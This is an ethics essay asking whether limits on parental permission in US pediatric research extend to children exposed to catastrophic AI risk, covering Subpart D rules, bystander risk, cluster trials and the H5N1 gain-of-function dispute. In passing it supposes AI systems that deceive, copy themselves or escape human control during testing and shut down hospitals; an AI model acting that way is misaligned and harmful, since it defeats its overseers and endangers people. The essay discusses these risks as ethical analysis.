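# Where the comparison between children in medical research and children exposed to AI risk breaks down

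## The limit on parental permission and the argument that extends it to AI risk

Parental permission is a parent's or guardian's agreement to let a child take part in research. Under United States regulations, a parent can normally keep a child out of any study, but can enroll a child only in a study that stays within limits the parent does not set. The limits are strictest for studies that cannot help the children who take part. With one rarely used exception, the risk in those studies must stay close to the risk of ordinary life, even if the parent is willing to accept more and the results would be very useful to other people.

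An argument by analogy extends this limit to artificial intelligence. Children as well as adults are exposed to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. According to this argument, if a mother cannot agree to a dangerous experiment on her son for the sake of strangers, then nobody could agree to catastrophic AI risk on his behalf. But the two cases differ, most obviously in that nobody enrolls the child in AI development. Whether such differences matter depends on what the research rules permit and why.

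### What a parent can permit

Medicine can't treat children well unless some of them take part in research. Their bodies handle many drugs differently from adults', and the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) warns that scaling down an adult dose by age or weight can give a child too little or too much of a drug, or cause side effects that adults never have. Yet a child usually lacks both the legal right and the maturity to consent.

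The US rules on this problem date from 1983. They form Subpart D of the federal regulations on human research (45 CFR 46) and, according to the online edition of the regulations (eCFR) in June 2026, still apply to research with children that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. An institutional review board, which is an ethics committee, can approve such a study only if it fits one of three categories. A fourth category covers studies that the board cannot approve itself. In all four, researchers must normally seek the parents' permission and the assent of children able to give it. Assent means that the child actively agrees, not just that the child doesn't object.

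Section 46.404 covers research that poses no more than minimal risk, which means harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The Institute of Medicine said boards should base this standard on the daily lives of average, healthy children. Its committee rejected a sliding standard that would allow more research risk for children who are ill or live in dangerous neighborhoods.

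Section 46.405 allows more than minimal risk if the procedure "holds out the prospect of direct benefit for the individual subject". It sets no fixed limit on the risk, but the board must find that the expected benefit to the subjects justifies it, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good for them as that of the available alternatives. A child with cancer may therefore enter a trial of a toxic drug if standard treatment does not offer a better balance. Benefits to later patients do not count towards justifying the risk. On the usual reading, a direct benefit must come from the intervention under study, so researchers cannot justify a higher risk by paying the family more.

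Section 46.406 covers research that poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. A board may approve it only if the risk is no more than "a minor increase over minimal risk" and the experience resembles what such children already go through, or can expect to, in their medical, social or school lives. The study must also be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about a disorder or condition the children have. In effect, this keeps healthy children under the minimal-risk limit.

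The exception is section 46.407. If a study fits none of these categories but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, the Secretary of HHS may approve it after consulting a panel of experts and inviting public comment. The study must follow "sound ethical principles". The text sets no upper limit on risk, and official bodies have disagreed about whether it implies one. According to *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk*, an article in the journal *IRB: Ethics & Human Research*, the Institute of Medicine assumed that there is a limit, while a committee advising the Secretary took the lack of a stated limit to mean that riskier studies are possible in principle. One panel considered a plan to give a drug that raises the number of stem cells in the blood to healthy children who were donating bone marrow to sick siblings. The panel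 judged the risk to be more than a minor increase over minimal. One member thought this ruled the study out, but others replied that the rules did not forbid it. The panel recommended approval, but even under this exception it relied on a possible benefit to the donors, who might gain psychologically from helping a brother or sister.

One parent's permission can be enough for research under sections 46.404 and 46.405, while both parents normally have to agree under 46.406 and 46.407. A parent can refuse, but a parent's willingness never raises the amount of risk that the board or the Secretary may approve in any of these categories.

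### Why there is a limit

The regulations include no explanation of why the limit on parental permission is set where it is. Three grounds can justify it, but they do not always support the same conclusion.

One reason to limit parental permission is that a child must not be used for other people's ends. An adult who volunteers for a risky study takes on its purpose as her own. A four-year-old cannot do that, so somebody else is using the child's body for a goal the child does not share. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out any risk without a benefit to the child, and some commentators hold that view. The National Commission whose recommendations led to the US rules did not go so far, but it described research above minimal risk with no direct benefit as raising the "most difficult ethical issues" of its four years of work. Two of its members dissented from allowing any such research.

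Another ground is that parents hold their authority in trust for the child, much as a trustee controls someone else's money, and may not risk the child's safety for causes of their own. The best evidence for this reading is a clause about neglected and abused children. It lets a board waive parental permission where permission is not a reasonable way to protect the subjects, provided another safeguard replaces it. The clause makes sense if permission exists to protect the child, but it would be odd if permission were a right that parents held for themselves.

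The last ground is fairness in how burdens are distributed, which is largely separate from how heavy they may be. Researchers could easily rely on the children who are easiest to reach or who have the fewest people looking out for them. The Institute of Medicine wanted no subgroup of children to carry an undue share, and Subpart D has special rules for wards of the state. Wards may enter research under sections 46.406 and 46.407 only if the research concerns their status as wards or takes place somewhere, such as a school, where most of the children in the study are not wards. Each ward also gets an independent advocate.

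Tom Burns does not accept the limit. In *The ethics of child participation in significantly risky non-therapeutic research*, he imagines an Ebola vaccine that has passed its safety trial in adults but still carries a small chance of death. Stopping the virus would require vaccinating children, so the vaccine must first be tested on healthy children. Burns would allow the trial. He argues that children have an interest in public health and share in its benefits, so they should be ready to contribute to it as adults are, and that parents can decide for those too young to understand. He also argues that the added risk looks relatively small next to the dangers that children in West Africa already face. The Institute of Medicine's committee rejected that kind of reasoning, but the point about shared benefit is harder to dismiss. Burns still thinks that exposing a child to a significant risk would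 almost certainly be wrong if the child could expect no direct or indirect benefit and could not give something close to informed consent.

### The argument about AI

In this argument, authorizing an exposure means making it permissible by agreeing to it, having the authority to do so. A proxy is anyone, such as a parent, guardian or public body, who decides for a person who cannot decide for themselves.

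1. A young child cannot authorize a serious risk to his or her own life.
2. A parent cannot authorize a risk to the child that is more than slightly above the risks of ordinary life, unless the exposure offers the child a direct benefit that justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives.
3. Catastrophic AI risk is more than slightly above the risks of ordinary life.
4. The development of the most advanced AI does not offer children a direct benefit that meets this test.
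5. The reasons for the limit on parents also hold outside research, wherever people expose a child to danger for purposes that are not the child's.
6. No other proxy has wider authority over a child's life than a parent has.
7. Therefore no proxy could authorize catastrophic AI risk on a child's behalf.

Premise 2 is a little stricter than US law, because of the exception in section 46.407, so it is best read as a moral claim that the law mostly follows. The argument relies on the analogy in premise 5. Subpart D does not cover a company that trains an AI model with its own money, so anyone who makes this argument has to show that the reasons behind the rules still apply to such a company.

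This child-centered version of the argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it have real advocates. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligent machine. In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) compared work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can solve problems in any domain) with human cloning and with certain medical and psychological experiments, which societies ban or restrict because of what they may do to the test subjects. He proposed review boards for AI research, modeled on those in medicine, that could deny funding to dangerous projects. The essay does not discuss consent. His objection was that such machines could harm people by outcompeting them in every domain and leaving humanity open to extinction. He added that the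 machines themselves might suffer.

Yampolskiy later raised the issue of consent in the *Roman Yampolskiy* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that going ahead means performing "an experiment on 8 billion humans without their consent". He added that people could not give informed consent even if they wanted to, since they do not understand what they would be agreeing to. Unlike a child's immaturity, this obstacle applies to adults too. It also leads more directly to the conclusion about proxies, because a mother who cannot know what she is agreeing to cannot give informed permission for her son, whatever the cap on risk. But if this argument works, no adult can authorize the risk even for himself, so children are no longer a special case. The argument also depends on AI being unpredictable in a very strong sense. Fridman objected that capabilities might grow slowly enough for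 people to gather data on the benefits and the risks.

Yampolskiy still compares AI development to laboratory research. In September, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he likened it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and advised, "Don't do that type of experiment." The host also asked whether Yampolskiy's own children know about the danger. He said they do, and the conversation moved on without any argument about who might accept the risk for them.

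Others have compared AI development to a mass experiment more loosely. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes individuals as subjects of a society-wide experiment, but its examples are students cheating with chatbots and lawyers filing invented citations rather than extinction. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said humanity has become a guinea pig in a large AI experiment and objected to the lack of independent oversight. These comparisons support the idea that AI development resembles research on people, but they don't include the steps of the argument about what a parent may permit.

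### The exposure, and some estimates of it

The exposure at issue comes from the existence of the most advanced AI systems, whoever uses them. It differs from the risks of a child's own use of AI, such as bad advice from a chatbot or an unhealthy attachment to one. Those risks matter, but a parent has some control over them because she can forbid the chatbot or limit its use. These restrictions don't protect the child from a pandemic that someone designed with AI's help or from a system that escapes human control on the other side of the world, dangers that even a family that has never owned a computer faces.

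*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. Among the five risks they rated most severe, the experts gave the highest chance of catastrophic harm to dangerous capabilities, which include the ability to deceive, design weapons, attack computers or self-copy. They estimated a 21.5 percent chance of such harm by late 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). With practical safeguards, the estimate was still above 10 percent.

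In that study, an outcome is "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democratic norms. A catastrophe by this definition might kill no children, and the panel's 21.5 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

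According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, personally judged the chance of human extinction over the next ten years to be above 10 percent. Yampolskiy's number is far higher, above 99 percent, but he told The Great Simplification that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He explained that he would likewise put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. His figure is also conditional on somebody building general superintelligence, so it doesn't include how likely that is.

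### How a difference can matter

Any two cases differ in many ways, so a difference refutes an analogy only if it bears on the reasons for carrying the conclusion from one case to the other. For example, Burns observes in his essay that parents drive their children to the shops and nobody objects to the risk. Perhaps whatever justifies the drive could also justify some research.

The drive was never acceptable because of an ethics committee, so the analogy survives the objection that no committee reviews a trip to the shops. A better objection is that the vaccine trial may be much more dangerous than the drive. This removes the premise that the risks are of similar size, which Burns concedes is probably false. Another difference helps him, because the drive serves one family's errands, while the vaccine could protect the child's whole community, including the child. If benefit excuses the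 drive, the trial's greater benefit supports his conclusion more strongly than the comparison alone does.

A difference between medical research and AI risk can affect the argument in any of these ways, or in two at once. The same difference can weaken the argument where it rests on one ground for the limit and strengthen it where it rests on another. If a difference removes a premise, the conclusion loses that support, but this doesn't make it false, and another argument might still establish it.

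### Authorizing a risk and justifying it

The argument concludes that no proxy could authorize catastrophic AI risk for a child. Whether anyone may impose the risk is a separate question, because agreement is only one way for an exposure to become permissible. Justifying an exposure means showing that it is permissible for reasons other than anyone's agreement.

A fire engine speeding through a town puts every child on the pavement at some risk, and no parent has agreed to it. If the risk is permissible, that is because the engine is on its way to help people in a burning house. Agreement can also be insufficient. A competent adult may be willing to join a dangerous study from which nobody would learn anything, but a US review board should still reject it, because the general rules on human research require both informed consent and risks that are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

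To get from the claim about proxies to a prohibition, the argument needs another step:

8. Nobody may impose a grave risk on a person unless that person or a proxy has authorized it.
9. Therefore nobody may impose catastrophic AI risk on children.

Within research, premise 8 is close to standard practice, although ethics committees can waive consent under set conditions. Outside research, it is much more contentious. The fire engine is not a clear counterexample, because the risk to any one child is small. War is a harder case for the premise. A country that fights off an invasion may put its children in grave danger, and people who think it has the right to fight do not usually claim that anyone consented on the children's behalf.

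The case for a prohibition does not need premise 8 either. In his 2013 essay, Yampolskiy argues for restricting the research directly from the size of the danger, and someone could accept his reasoning while rejecting everything above about parents and proxies. Someone could also consistently accept the argument above through step 7 and still think that AI development may go ahead, for example because the diseases it might cure justify the risk.

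## Nobody enrolls the child: research subjects and bystanders

The rules on parental permission protect children whom somebody wants to enroll in a study, but nobody enrolls children in AI development. If an AI system escapes human control, a girl in Nairobi may die because of it, even though no company chose her, needed her or asked her parents anything. A defender of AI development could say the research rules are therefore irrelevant to her. Her parents could answer that, for the same reason, she is worse off than a research subject.

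### What enrollment does

A trial that ran in Kenya from 2010 to 2012 shows how much work enrolling a child can take. It was a cluster trial, in which researchers assigned whole schools, 101 in all, to receive malaria testing and treatment, training for teachers in how to teach reading, both, or neither. *Challenges for consent and community engagement in the conduct of cluster randomized trial* (Okello, Jones and colleagues, 2013) describes how field workers explained the study to parents at school meetings. They came back a week or two later for parents who had missed the first meeting or wanted time to think, then went from house to house to find the rest. Parents asked how much blood the team would take and whether it would secretly test for HIV. A few mothers agreed and then withdrew because their husbands had overruled them. The team also sought the children's assent. In the schools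 assigned to malaria testing, health workers tested the pupils and treated everyone who tested positive, including those with no symptoms.

Enrollment made researchers answerable to particular, named children. The researchers had to tell the parents what would happen, let families leave, keep checking on the children and act on what they found. They also needed the children for the study itself, because its results came from the children's blood samples and test scores.

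Unlike a child in a medical study, a child who is only exposed to AI risk has no relationship with the people who create the risk. Nobody at an AI company knows her name, has told her parents what could happen to her, or checks on her, and the company would learn nothing about its model by examining her. She is spared the burden of being used to produce knowledge for others, but she also has no research staff whose job is to look after her.

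### Who counts as a research subject

Under the main US rules, a research subject is a living person whom an investigator gets information about by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A bystander is someone who faces risk from an activity without taking part in it. The girl in Nairobi is a bystander by these definitions, because nobody is collecting data about her.

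Cluster trials make it harder to distinguish research subjects from bystanders. If researchers treat a village's water supply, they may never meet most of the people who drink from it. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* warns that such trials can affect people "quite remote from the study itself". In *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011) proposed a general definition of a research subject as anyone whose interests a study's interventions may compromise.

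If training an advanced AI model counts as research, that definition on its own seems to cover every child on earth. But McRae and colleagues narrow it with four criteria. A person is a subject only if investigators intervene on her directly, deliberately intervene on her by manipulating her environment, interact with her to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about her. So if a trial trains doctors to prescribe better, the doctors are subjects, but their patients, whom the trial affects only indirectly, usually aren't. Other writers disagree and count every patient whose care might change.

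McRae and colleagues considered a case very close to AI. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is a systematic investigation that aims at general knowledge. They asked whether everyone on earth would be a research subject if its collisions could in theory produce microscopic black holes. They thought this plainly went too far, and concluded that a change to the environment makes someone a subject only if the researchers designed it to affect that person directly. They traced the clause about environments to studies such as those in which people lived in simulated fallout shelters so that researchers could learn how crowding and changes in air quality, temperature and drinking water affected them.

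Whether children are subjects of AI development therefore depends on what "indirectly" means. If it means that the harm reaches the child through other people's decisions, only some AI risks are indirect. A terrorist who uses a model to design a virus makes a decision that comes between the company and the child, but a system that breaks out of the company's own tests and shuts down hospitals may harm the child without any such decision. If "indirectly" means that the researchers were aiming at something else, all catastrophic AI risk is indirect, because no company is trying to find out what a catastrophe does to children. McRae and colleagues mainly use the second sense, so on their view the children are not subjects.

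A child who talks to a chatbot may still be a subject of another study, for instance if the company analyzes her conversations. She would then have a claim to privacy in that study, but that claim is unrelated to the risk that a later model kills her.

The exclusion is harder to justify for AI. One reason McRae and colleagues gave for excluding the patients was that their doctors still had to act in the patients' best interests, so the trial did not put their welfare at risk. No professional with that duty protects a child from an AI company's decisions. The collider question also sounds absurd partly because physicists consider the danger negligible. If they thought the machine had a one in ten chance of destroying the earth, calling everyone a research subject would still be odd, but nobody would think that made it acceptable to switch the machine on.

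### Using a child and harming a child

The first reason for the limit on parents was that nobody may use a child for other people's ends. An AI company doesn't seem to use the children it endangers, so this reason may not apply.

The usual tool for this question is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The standard version has four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. The stock example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, compared with a pilot who bombs those people to demoralize the enemy.

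This doctrine is bad at separating enrolled children from bystanders. A researcher who gives a child an experimental drug doesn't want the child to get sick, and the study usually doesn't depend on the child getting sick, so harm to an enrolled child is normally a side effect too. *The Inclusion Of Children In Non-therapeutic Medical Research* even uses double effect to defend some studies that offer the child no treatment. Human challenge trials are an exception, because researchers infect healthy volunteers on purpose and the infection itself is a means. According to *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, exposure to a serious risk is also a means, in this case to a financial end, if hazard pay is the only plausible reason for someone to accept it. But most pediatric drug trials would raise no problem if the only problem were intended harm.

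The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a better version in 1989. Quinn asked whether someone intends to involve the victims, rather than whether he intends to harm them. In what Quinn called direct harmful agency, a person deliberately involves others in something to further his purpose, and the harm to them comes at least partly from that involvement. In indirect harmful agency, he intends no such involvement, or the involvement he intends isn't what harms them. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because the person treats the victims as if they were there for his purposes.

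One of Quinn's pairs of examples is close to medical research. Doctors face a new, deadly disease and can't treat everyone. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease works. They expect to do as much good in the long run either way, and they don't intend anyone's death in either version. Yet the second seems worse, which Quinn explains by saying that the doctors are using the untreated patients as guinea pigs.

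On this test, an enrolled child is a victim of direct agency if the study injures her, even if everyone hoped she would stay well. The researchers needed her in the study, as a vaccine trial in toddlers needs toddlers, and being in it is what hurt her. A child exposed to AI risk is not a victim of direct agency, because the AI company's plan would work just as well without her. The company could train a dangerous model in a world with no children in it.

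Companies may train models on things that children have written, and some children are customers, but neither is what endangers their lives. A boy whose homework questions improved a chatbot is in no more danger from a runaway AI system than a boy who has never touched a computer, so the danger to him is still indirect under Quinn's definition.

Some bioethicists have made the same distinction within research. Walen (2020) argues in *Using, risking, and consent* that researchers use their subjects, but not bystanders, as a means, and so must normally get subjects' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk. Helen Frowe argues in *Bystanders, risks, and consent* that it can be permissible to expose a person to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others without that person's consent. She also thinks that how much risk a trial may impose on bystanders should depend on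 how much good the trial can do.

But a side effect still needs a justification, and a more harmful one needs a stronger justification. A demolition crew that blows up a building without checking whether anyone is inside is to blame for the deaths, even though it used nobody. *The moral imperative to approve pregnant women's participation in randomized clinical trials* invokes double effect to defend trials on complications of pregnancy and in newborns, but only if the harm is much smaller than the expected gains. Frowe's view also sets a limit, since a trial with little to offer can justify imposing only a little risk on the people around it.

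So the argument about AI has to rest on a comparison of harms and benefits here, rather than on a strict rule against using people. The number of children endangered matters little under such a rule but a great deal in a comparison, and hardly any side effect could be larger than the death of every child alive. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may still think the comparison favors going ahead, but now has to make the case.

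### What researchers owe to bystanders

According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), US research rules still set no specific limit on the risks that a study may impose on bystanders, the people outside it, and researchers don't need their consent. Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, began writing about this gap in 2005. He had been working on gene therapy, in which patients can shed modified viruses that may reach other people. He defines bystander risk as the prospect that identifiable people or groups other than the subjects will be harmed as "a direct consequence of the research activities". His definition appears in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop at the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the US rules.

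The issue got more attention after scientists proposed in 2016 to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up vaccine development. The volunteers might have passed the virus to sexual partners, and through them to fetuses, and nobody knew how long they would stay infectious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked an expert panel for advice. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who served on it, told the OHRP workshop that earlier challenge trials had typically kept the risk to outsiders near zero. The Zika trial could not do that at the time. The panel did not think the trial's value to society was great enough to justify the risk, and recommended that the NIH not go ahead yet.

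Members of the panel then published a commentary in *Science*, *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). The lead author, Seema Shah, complained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for bystander risk, because ethics committees are only responsible for protecting the subjects. Shah and colleagues wanted funding agencies to take charge. They would identify proposals with a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and those where the risk is contentious and the value to society depends heavily on circumstances. Reviewers from a national pool would then judge whether such a trial should go ahead and with what precautions, and publish their opinion.

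SACHRP, a committee that advises the Secretary of HHS, preferred to give the job to the existing ethics committees. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that ethics committees identify risks to people outside a study and try to reduce them, at least where the risks are more than minimal. The committees should consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research (its "causal proximity"). Under both proposals, bystanders would have no power to veto a study.

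Bioethicists also disagree about how much risk is too much. OHRP reports that Fernandez Lynch compared bystanders with subjects enrolled under a waiver of consent, which US rules allow only if the risk is minimal. She saw no need to protect bystanders more than those subjects, as a near-zero limit would. On this comparison, minimal risk is the right limit for both. But she also pointed out that the law on accidents and injuries is looser. It lets people impose risks on others without consent as long as they behave reasonably, which depends on the value of the activity, whether there is a safer way to do it and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. She said that which standard applies depends on whether research risks are special. Shah saw no good moral distinction between bystanders and subjects who do not consent, and supported an upper limit on risk for both.

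Catastrophic AI risk would exceed the minimal-risk limit even if the true danger were a small fraction of what the experts in the Delphi study estimated. The outcome of the reasonableness test is harder to predict because it depends heavily on how valuable AI is and whether developers could achieve the same benefits more safely. But a six-year-old's inability to protect herself would count against the company.

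Kimmelman's definition leaves out harm from the knowledge that research produces, and US ethics committees are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. SACHRP goes further and treats even a foreseeable harm as remote if it depends on a chain of later events. On these terms, an AI system that escapes during testing creates a bystander risk, but a terrorist's use of a published model to design a pandemic probably does not. At the OHRP workshop, the bioethicist David Resnik also wanted to limit the concern to third parties whom researchers can identify. He thought that worrying about people they can't identify is more like making public policy. Shah disagreed, because an infected volunteer can pass a virus to strangers as well as to a spouse. Still, most of this literature is about people near a study, such as partners, relatives and neighbors, and Resnik's comparison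 to public policy fits AI rather well.

### Experiments that could start a pandemic

The closest precedent for applying research ethics to a whole population is a dispute about influenza. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Supporters hoped the results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines against them. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a lab.

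In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) based their objection on the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors. Its principles require that an experiment's risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that the experiment promise useful results that no other method can provide. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these principles apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the public.

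Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate starts from the infection rate in US laboratories with the second-highest level of containment, which is about two per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one infection. Simple models of how a virus spreads gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one accidental flu infection would start an outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 1 to 11 percent that a research program of this modest size would cause an outbreak. They also noted that laboratories elsewhere may be less careful, and that the H1N1 flu strain that reappeared in 1977 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident.

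They also argued that the benefits were doubtful. Vaccine developers said they had made many vaccines without understanding in molecular detail how a virus spreads. Surveillance was too slow for a list of dangerous mutations to be useful, since most H5N1 sequences from birds in one major public database were more than eight months old when they appeared there. The same mutation could also have different effects in different strains. Scientists seemed likely to learn more from safer methods, such as computer models and experiments on single viral proteins.

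Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies, later replied that average infection rates were a poor measure of the risk at his own laboratory, which took many extra precautions. His objection to the number is fair, but it doesn't address the point about safer alternatives. Applying the Nuremberg Code is also open to objection, because the code is about research on human subjects. Michael Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors accept this but think the moral ideas behind the code apply to risky research in general.

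Lipsitch and Galvani did not carry over the whole Nuremberg Code, however. Its first and best-known principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is absolutely essential, but they don't ask whether the billions of people a flu pandemic could reach have consented. They ask whether the benefit is big enough and whether there is a safer way to get it. Their argument is therefore about whether anyone can justify the risk, not whether anyone can authorize it, and it works the same way for children and adults. It also offers little on fairness. Ibo van de Poel, who drew on three codes for *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Nuremberg Code and two later ones, found no specific obligations of justice in the Nuremberg Code.

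Someone could ask the same two questions about AI without mentioning parents. The answers would be less certain, because laboratories have decades of records on accidental infections, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control and causing a catastrophe.

### The parents' side of the limit

Nobody enrolls the child exposed to AI risk, which weakens the argument where it rests on the wrong of using her. Parents still can't accept the risk for her, because they hold her life in trust, and that limits their authority however the danger arises. Suppose a flu laboratory offers the couple next door $50,000 a year to accept a 1 percent annual chance that an accident kills their son. The laboratory has no use for the boy and would be happier if the family moved away. The parents still can't make the deal, because the life they would be risking is his. They couldn't agree for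 free either, even if they admired the research. If that is right, this reason for limiting parents' authority also holds outside research, and parents have no more authority to accept catastrophic AI risk for a child than to accept the laboratory's offer.

A child who is merely exposed to what an AI company builds is worse off than a child in a trial, because the company owes him none of the protections that a trial requires. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee has to approve the risk to its subjects, and someone normally has to explain that risk to their parents. During the trial, researchers have to watch for harm, and the family can take the child out.

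## Exposure nobody can refuse: how research ethics treats whole populations

Taking a child out of a trial protects her only if it ends her exposure. In a drug trial it usually does, because she stops taking the drug. But suppose researchers add fluoride to a town's water to measure how much tooth decay it prevents. A mother who objects can have her son's dental records deleted from the study, but he will still drink the water at school and at his friends' houses.

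As with a shared water supply, families can't opt out of catastrophic AI risk, whatever they decide about their own use of AI. Research ethics has fairly settled rules for people who can't avoid exposure, and they limit the risk to adults as strictly as the risk to children.

### What refusing is for

Researchers generally have to tell people that taking part is voluntary, that they may withdraw at any time, and that their medical care won't suffer if they do. In *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011) connect these promises to the main moral difficulty of research, which is that it puts a person at risk mostly for the benefit of others. An adult who consents adopts the study's purpose as her own, so the researchers are no longer treating her as a mere object, like a tennis ball or a keyboard. On this view,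 consent is a key part of what makes the risk acceptable, though it isn't enough by itself.

Consent can only do this if the person could also have refused. McRae and colleagues give the example of a malaria trial in rural Punjab, in Pakistan. The researchers divided 180 square kilometers into nine sectors. In some they sprayed one of two preparations of a new insecticide inside every home, storeroom and animal shed, and in the rest they sprayed nothing. The insecticide cut one kind of malaria by 95 percent and another by 80 percent. McRae and colleagues conclude that refusal in such a trial is meaningless, because a family that kept the sprayers out of its own house couldn't stay out of every other building in the village, and the insecticide still had half its effect after about six months.

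Asking everyone would also have been a lot of work, since each sector had about 2,000 residents, but with enough money for field workers the team could have asked all 18,000 people. If one resident had then said no, the team could still have respected her refusal only by canceling the spraying around her.

Public messaging can also reach people who have no chance to refuse it. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) mentions anti-smoking advertising campaigns, which can affect everyone in a town as well as visitors and people driving through. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* describes a similar case in hospitals, a trial of different ways of bathing patients to prevent infections, in which a hospital may adopt one method for everybody. Asking each patient for consent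 isn't meaningful there, because the patient has no choice to make.

A villager in Punjab could in principle have moved away, but people are supposed to be able to withdraw from research without penalty, and having to leave home is a large penalty. Nobody can escape catastrophic AI risk, even by moving.

### Asking about each part of a trial separately

The Ottawa Statement contains 15 recommendations for cluster trials. A committee that follows it must examine each part of a trial separately before deciding whose consent the researchers need.

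The committee first identifies the participants, using nearly the same four criteria as McRae and colleagues' definition of a research subject. Weijer and colleagues also include the comparison group. If villagers with sprayed houses are participants, so are villagers with unsprayed houses, because going without the insecticide could harm them.

The committee then looks at what the trial does to each participant. A person may still have a real choice even if researchers randomly assigned their group. McRae and colleagues describe a trial in Nepal of an antiseptic for newborns' umbilical stumps. The researchers randomly assigned groups of households before most of the mothers were pregnant, so they could not have asked these women to consent to the assignment. But they asked for consent in the sixth month of pregnancy, and a woman who refused avoided both the study treatment and the data collection.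 She could avoid the treatment because the antiseptic was applied to one baby at a time.

For each part of the trial, the committee finally asks whether it can waive consent, letting the researchers go ahead without it. The Ottawa Statement allows a waiver only if the research isn't feasible without one and the interventions and data collection pose no more than minimal risk. The researchers have to prove both. They may still put up posters or hand out leaflets about the study, but this doesn't count as getting consent.

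In Punjab, a committee could have waived consent to the spraying because residents couldn't avoid it and indoor spraying was already the main way of preventing malaria in Pakistan. But McRae and colleagues think the researchers needed consent for the blood tests. The team took blood from people with fevers and from 200 to 300 schoolchildren in each sector, before and after the spraying. A blood test carries little risk, but the team tested people one at a time and could have asked each of them, or the children's parents, for consent. The village elders had agreed to the study, but gatekeepers like them can't consent on the villagers' behalf.

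US rules are similar. A committee may waive consent only if the risk is no more than minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably do it with the identifiers removed. Where appropriate, they must give subjects more information afterwards.

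A study has to meet all of these conditions, so even extreme difficulty in obtaining consent can't make up for a higher risk. According to *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research*, a trial that assigns whole medical centers to one of two methods of clamping newborns' umbilical cords could not practically run in the United States if either method posed more than minimal risk. As a partial solution, SACHRP, the federal advisory committee, has proposed letting ethics committees judge each group in a trial separately, so that researchers would need consent only in the group with the higher risk.

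Weijer and colleagues also warn researchers not to choose a cluster design because they think it exempts them from seeking consent. Without a rule like this, anyone who wanted to avoid asking for consent would have a reason to make the exposure unavoidable. The limit on risk removes much of that incentive, because a dangerous exposure doesn't qualify for a consent waiver even if it is unavoidable.

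In *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025) sorted criticisms of the Statement from 53 publications into 24 gaps. Critics wanted to know when a trial counts as minimal risk, when consent is infeasible, whether letting people opt out is enough, and when researchers need children's own assent. They also asked what researchers owe to bystanders, such as people who live where a dengue trial releases mosquitoes. The number of gaps is a poor measure of the Statement's quality, because many of them are requests for more detail and 21 of the 53 publications shared an author with the Statement or its supporting papers. None of the four gaps about consent is a demand to let researchers impose more than minimal risk without consent.

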